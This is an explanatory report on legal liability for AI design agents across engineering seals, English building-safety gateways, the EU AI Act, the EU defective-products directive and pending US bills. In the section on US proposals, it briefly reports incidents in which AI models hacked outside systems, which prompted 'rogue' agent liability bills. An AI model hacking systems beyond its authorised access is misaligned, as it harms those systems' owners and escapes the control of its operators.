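The people and companies that approve a design are responsible for it today, even if an agent did most of the work. An agent can't hold a licence, seal a drawing or pay compensation. It is less clear whether the agent's developer must also pay when a design causes harm. A new EU directive makes such claims possible from 9 December 2026, but the US Congress has not settled the question.

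Each approval also covers an object at one scale, such as a chemical, a stent or a building. None of the main approval regimes explicitly requires anyone to review a borrowed idea that links two scales.

### Materials and parts

When a laboratory makes a compound that an agent proposed, the employer is responsible for the workers' safety. US workplace rules require laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a written safety plan, and the employer has to determine whether a new compound is hazardous. For example, Pires and colleagues asked their agent for a non-toxic solar-cell material, and it proposed Sr₂ZnP₂, a phosphide. Many metal phosphides release a toxic gas when they get wet. Molecular design tools can propose hazardous substances, by accident or on request, so a laboratory should screen proposals before making anything.

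Chemical regulators usually get involved only after the research stage. In the EU, a company must register most substances once it makes or imports a tonne a year. In the US, it must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially. Both systems exempt much research, so an automated laboratory that makes hundreds of compounds a gram at a time works mainly under its own safety plan.

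The manufacturer of a part such as a stent has to show that the finished device is safe. Reviewers look at test results, so a design based on a false analogy can pass if those results are good. That is reasonable, because only the finished device affects the patient.

### Responsible charge and the engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer seals the plans for many buildings and public works, and may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement "from conception to completion", with the engineer making the decisions or supervising those who do. Reviewing finished drawings doesn't count if the engineer had no part in the design. State rules are similar. North Carolina requires engineers to be able to change or reject work in progress and answer questions about the decisions behind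 it, according to *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), an NCDOT training document.

An engineer who sees only the final drawing from an agent's 20-step process is not in responsible charge under NSPE's definition, however carefully they check that drawing.

NSPE's ethics board considered a milder case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, whose mentor had just retired, used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required.

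The board did not object to the tools themselves, but it concluded that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge over them. It compared AI to an engineering intern who works within constraints the engineer sets and whose recommendations the engineer has to challenge and understand. The board judged the report only partly ethical, because it lacked citations and the engineer had uploaded the client's information without permission. It considered this upload equivalent to publishing the information, though that depends on the setup, since an engineer can run open-source software on their own computer.

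The opinion is less clear about disclosure. Its discussion treats AI's contribution as something the engineer should have credited, but its conclusion finds no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it. NSPE's opinions are only guidance, and state licensing boards enforce the law.

The society's code also bars engineers from sealing work in fields where they lack competence. A façade engineer who seals a bone-inspired panel probably doesn't need to be a biologist, because the panel's safety depends on wind, aluminium and fixings. But the engineer would not be competent to certify the agent's description of how bone works.

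### Dutyholders and gateways in England

Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. Under the Act and related regulations, the client, designers and contractors on a building project in England have legal responsibilities as "dutyholders". A principal designer must plan, manage and monitor the design work so that the building will comply with the regulations if the contractor follows the design. Dutyholders must be competent people or organisations, so a firm can't pass its duty to an agent.

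Residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys also go through three gateways, while hospitals and care homes of that size go through only the last two:

- **Planning.** The applicant shows how fire safety has shaped the site and layout.
- **Before construction.** Work can't start until the Building Safety Regulator approves the design.
- **Completion.** Nobody may move in until the regulator issues a certificate.

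After the second gateway, the regulator must approve major changes before the contractor makes them. This limits one of the main attractions of a chained agent, its ability to update every later step when an earlier one changes. The agent might update a drawing in minutes, but the drawing would no longer show the approved design.

An ordinary office block doesn't go through these gateways, so an English version of the Eastgate Centre would not need the regulator's approval. The dutyholder rules and normal building control would still apply.

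### Consultation, environmental assessment and courts

A planning authority remains responsible for a plan that an agent drafts. It usually has to consult the public, and English courts expect it to do so while the proposal is still at a formative stage, to give people enough information and time to respond, and to consider their answers conscientiously. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled against Haringey council for consulting on cuts to council-tax support without telling residents about the alternatives it had rejected. An agent that quickly produces a polished plan makes this mistake easier to make, because the plan can look finished before anyone has seen the alternatives.

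Environmental assessment comes closest to examining the reasoning behind a plan. For a large project in the EU, the developer must describe the alternatives it studied, its forecasting methods and the main uncertainties. In the US, federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of their major decisions, but in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give those assessments substantial deference.

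Courts generally review whether an authority acted lawfully and followed the right procedure. They do not choose between competing values and rarely judge the quality of a forecast. A council could therefore base a plan on a poor analogy and the plan could still be lawful, provided the council had some evidence and consulted properly.

England's Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, asks people to say when they have used AI to create or alter evidence, and to name the tool. This is stricter than NSPE's conclusion about disclosure.

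### Who reviews the idea between two scales?

Several regimes come close to requiring a review of a transferred idea, but only as part of approving something else.

| Regime | What someone approves | Where a transferred idea might come up |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical rules | A substance and its uses | Rarely, because the rules concern hazards and exposure |
| Medical device rules | A finished device | The manufacturer's design records and risk analysis |
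| Responsible charge | Plans for one project | The engineer's involvement from the start |
| England's second gateway | One high-risk building | The explanation of how the design meets the regulations |
| Environmental assessment | A project or plan | The account of forecasting methods and uncertainties |

In the invented façade project from the previous section, the engineer's approval covers the bone-inspired panel, and the council's vote covers the district rule. The law doesn't require anyone to sign for the assumption that connects them, that shaded buildings would save as much energy as sunny ones.

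This gap seems to matter much more for a district than for a panel, because nobody can test a district before approving the plan. A laboratory can test a panel until it breaks, so making a building safe arguably doesn't require a true theory of bone. Until a regulator addresses the gap, a client could close it with a contract that requires a named reviewer and a transfer record wherever an idea changes scale.

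### Are design agents high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Most design agents probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which carries the Act's heaviest duties for permitted systems. A system can fall into this category if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an independent body to assess, as it does for lifts and many medical devices. It can also do so if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the operation of road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex III does not mention architecture, structural engineering or town planning, and the Act's list of product laws, as adopted in 2024, does not include the law on construction products.

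Small differences in an agent's task can change how the law classifies it. An agent that proposes a road layout is probably not high-risk, but one that controls traffic signals to help keep traffic safe could be. Software that shapes an implant for a particular patient may itself be a medical device, while an agent that helps a manufacturer improve its standard stent probably isn't.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A design office could sensibly adopt these rules for its own gates, though they don't require anyone to check the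 analogy behind a design.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. The regulation moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of systems that generate synthetic images already have to make the output detectable as AI-generated. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. The rule probably covers tools that produce realistic pictures of a proposed street, so it could affect planning consultations.

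### When software counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

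If one of the façade panels breaks under ice and injures a passer-by, the passer-by can claim against the panel's manufacturer, because the panel is a product even though it is fixed to a building. The computer file that controlled the cutting machine is also a product. The engineer's design service is not a product, so national negligence law governs any claim against the engineer.

The passer-by might also claim against the developer of the design agent, but information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The developer could argue that a drawing is also only information, which an engineer chose to use. The passer-by could answer that the defect is in the software that produced the drawing. No court has yet applied the new directive to this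 question. The passer-by's argument seems stronger if the agent's file ran the machine directly than if an engineer read its report and made a decision.

Some of the directive's rules would help the passer-by:

- If the agent is defective, the engineer's failure to catch the error does not reduce the developer's liability to the passer-by.
- If proving the defect is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, a court can presume it once the passer-by shows that it is likely. The passer-by does not have to explain how the AI system works.
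- Developers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

However, the directive covers only harm to people, their property and their non-professional data. It excludes property used only for work and purely financial losses, so a council whose shading rule saves half the expected energy would have no claim. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but buildings often last 50 to 100 years.

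Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, following a correction that moved the cutoff by a day. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it. Each EU country has to pass its own law to implement the directive. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

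### Where US proposals stand

No federal law in the United States settles who pays when an AI system makes a design error, so state law on negligence and defective products mostly governs such cases. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that senior figures in and around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new rules. But courts have set few precedents for dividing blame between the company that develops an AI system and the one that uses it.

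The proposal most relevant to engineers is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would protect developers, unless they were reckless, from civil claims over errors that occur when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the product's test results, limitations and guiding instructions, and update them within 30 days of a new version or the discovery of a serious new type of failure.

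More recent proposals would increase developers' liability, most of them in response to incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. Senator Josh Hawley's plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill on hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have released a discussion draft (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The act would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,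 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

| Proposal | Main effect on liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protects developers when a professional uses the tool | In committee |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for developers and operators over hacking | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft |
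| SAFE AI Act | Civil penalties for breaking federal safety requirements | Discussion draft |

A beam that is too thin is quite different from a hacked hospital, so even if Congress passed one of the newer proposals, a court might still have to decide whether the law covers an error such as a wrong snow load.

### Should the signer carry all the liability?

Supporters of the RISE Act want professionals to remain responsible for the advice they give. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the sponsor's office names engineers among those who must verify an AI system's output. The engineer knows the site, chooses the tool and can reject the result. Engineers can check a beam without seeing inside the model. For decades they have used analysis programs whose code they can't read and checked the results with separate calculations.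 Shifting blame is also harder when one person is clearly responsible.

These are good reasons to hold the engineer responsible for a misread load, which a second calculation from the client's brief would reveal. They are weaker for faults that become apparent only across many projects. Suppose an agent uses an outdated snow load in 2% of projects. An engineering firm that uses the agent on 20 projects has about a two-in-three chance of never encountering the error. A developer whose agent works on 10,000 projects would have about 200 cases to learn from. The developer can also change the model after the firm has tested it.

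The RISE Act tries to solve this by protecting developers from liability in exchange for disclosure. But a developer has to report a new type of failure only after discovering it, so a developer that doesn't look for failures has less to report. A court might consider that reckless, but an injured person would have to prove it.

Others would put more responsibility on developers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at Hawley's hearing to adopt strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. NSPE (2023) argues instead that people who design or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Either change could make design agents more expensive, or lead developers to prohibit their use for structural work. Strict liability could also make engineers less careful if they expected the developer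 to pay.

It is probably fairest to assign responsibility to whoever could have caught the error. The engineer would be responsible for the site, the loads and the decision to use the design. The agent's developer would be responsible for recurring faults, undisclosed changes, and failures it knew about or should have looked for.

If a transferred idea fails, either the engineer or the agent's developer could be mainly at fault. If the transfer record for the mantis shrimp panel includes a warning that nobody has tested whether the twist deflects cracks, and an engineer relies on the twist anyway, the engineer is mainly at fault. If the agent dropped that warning when it summarised the idea for the next step, the developer deserves much more of the blame. The provenance record would show which of these happened. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose such evidence.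 If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
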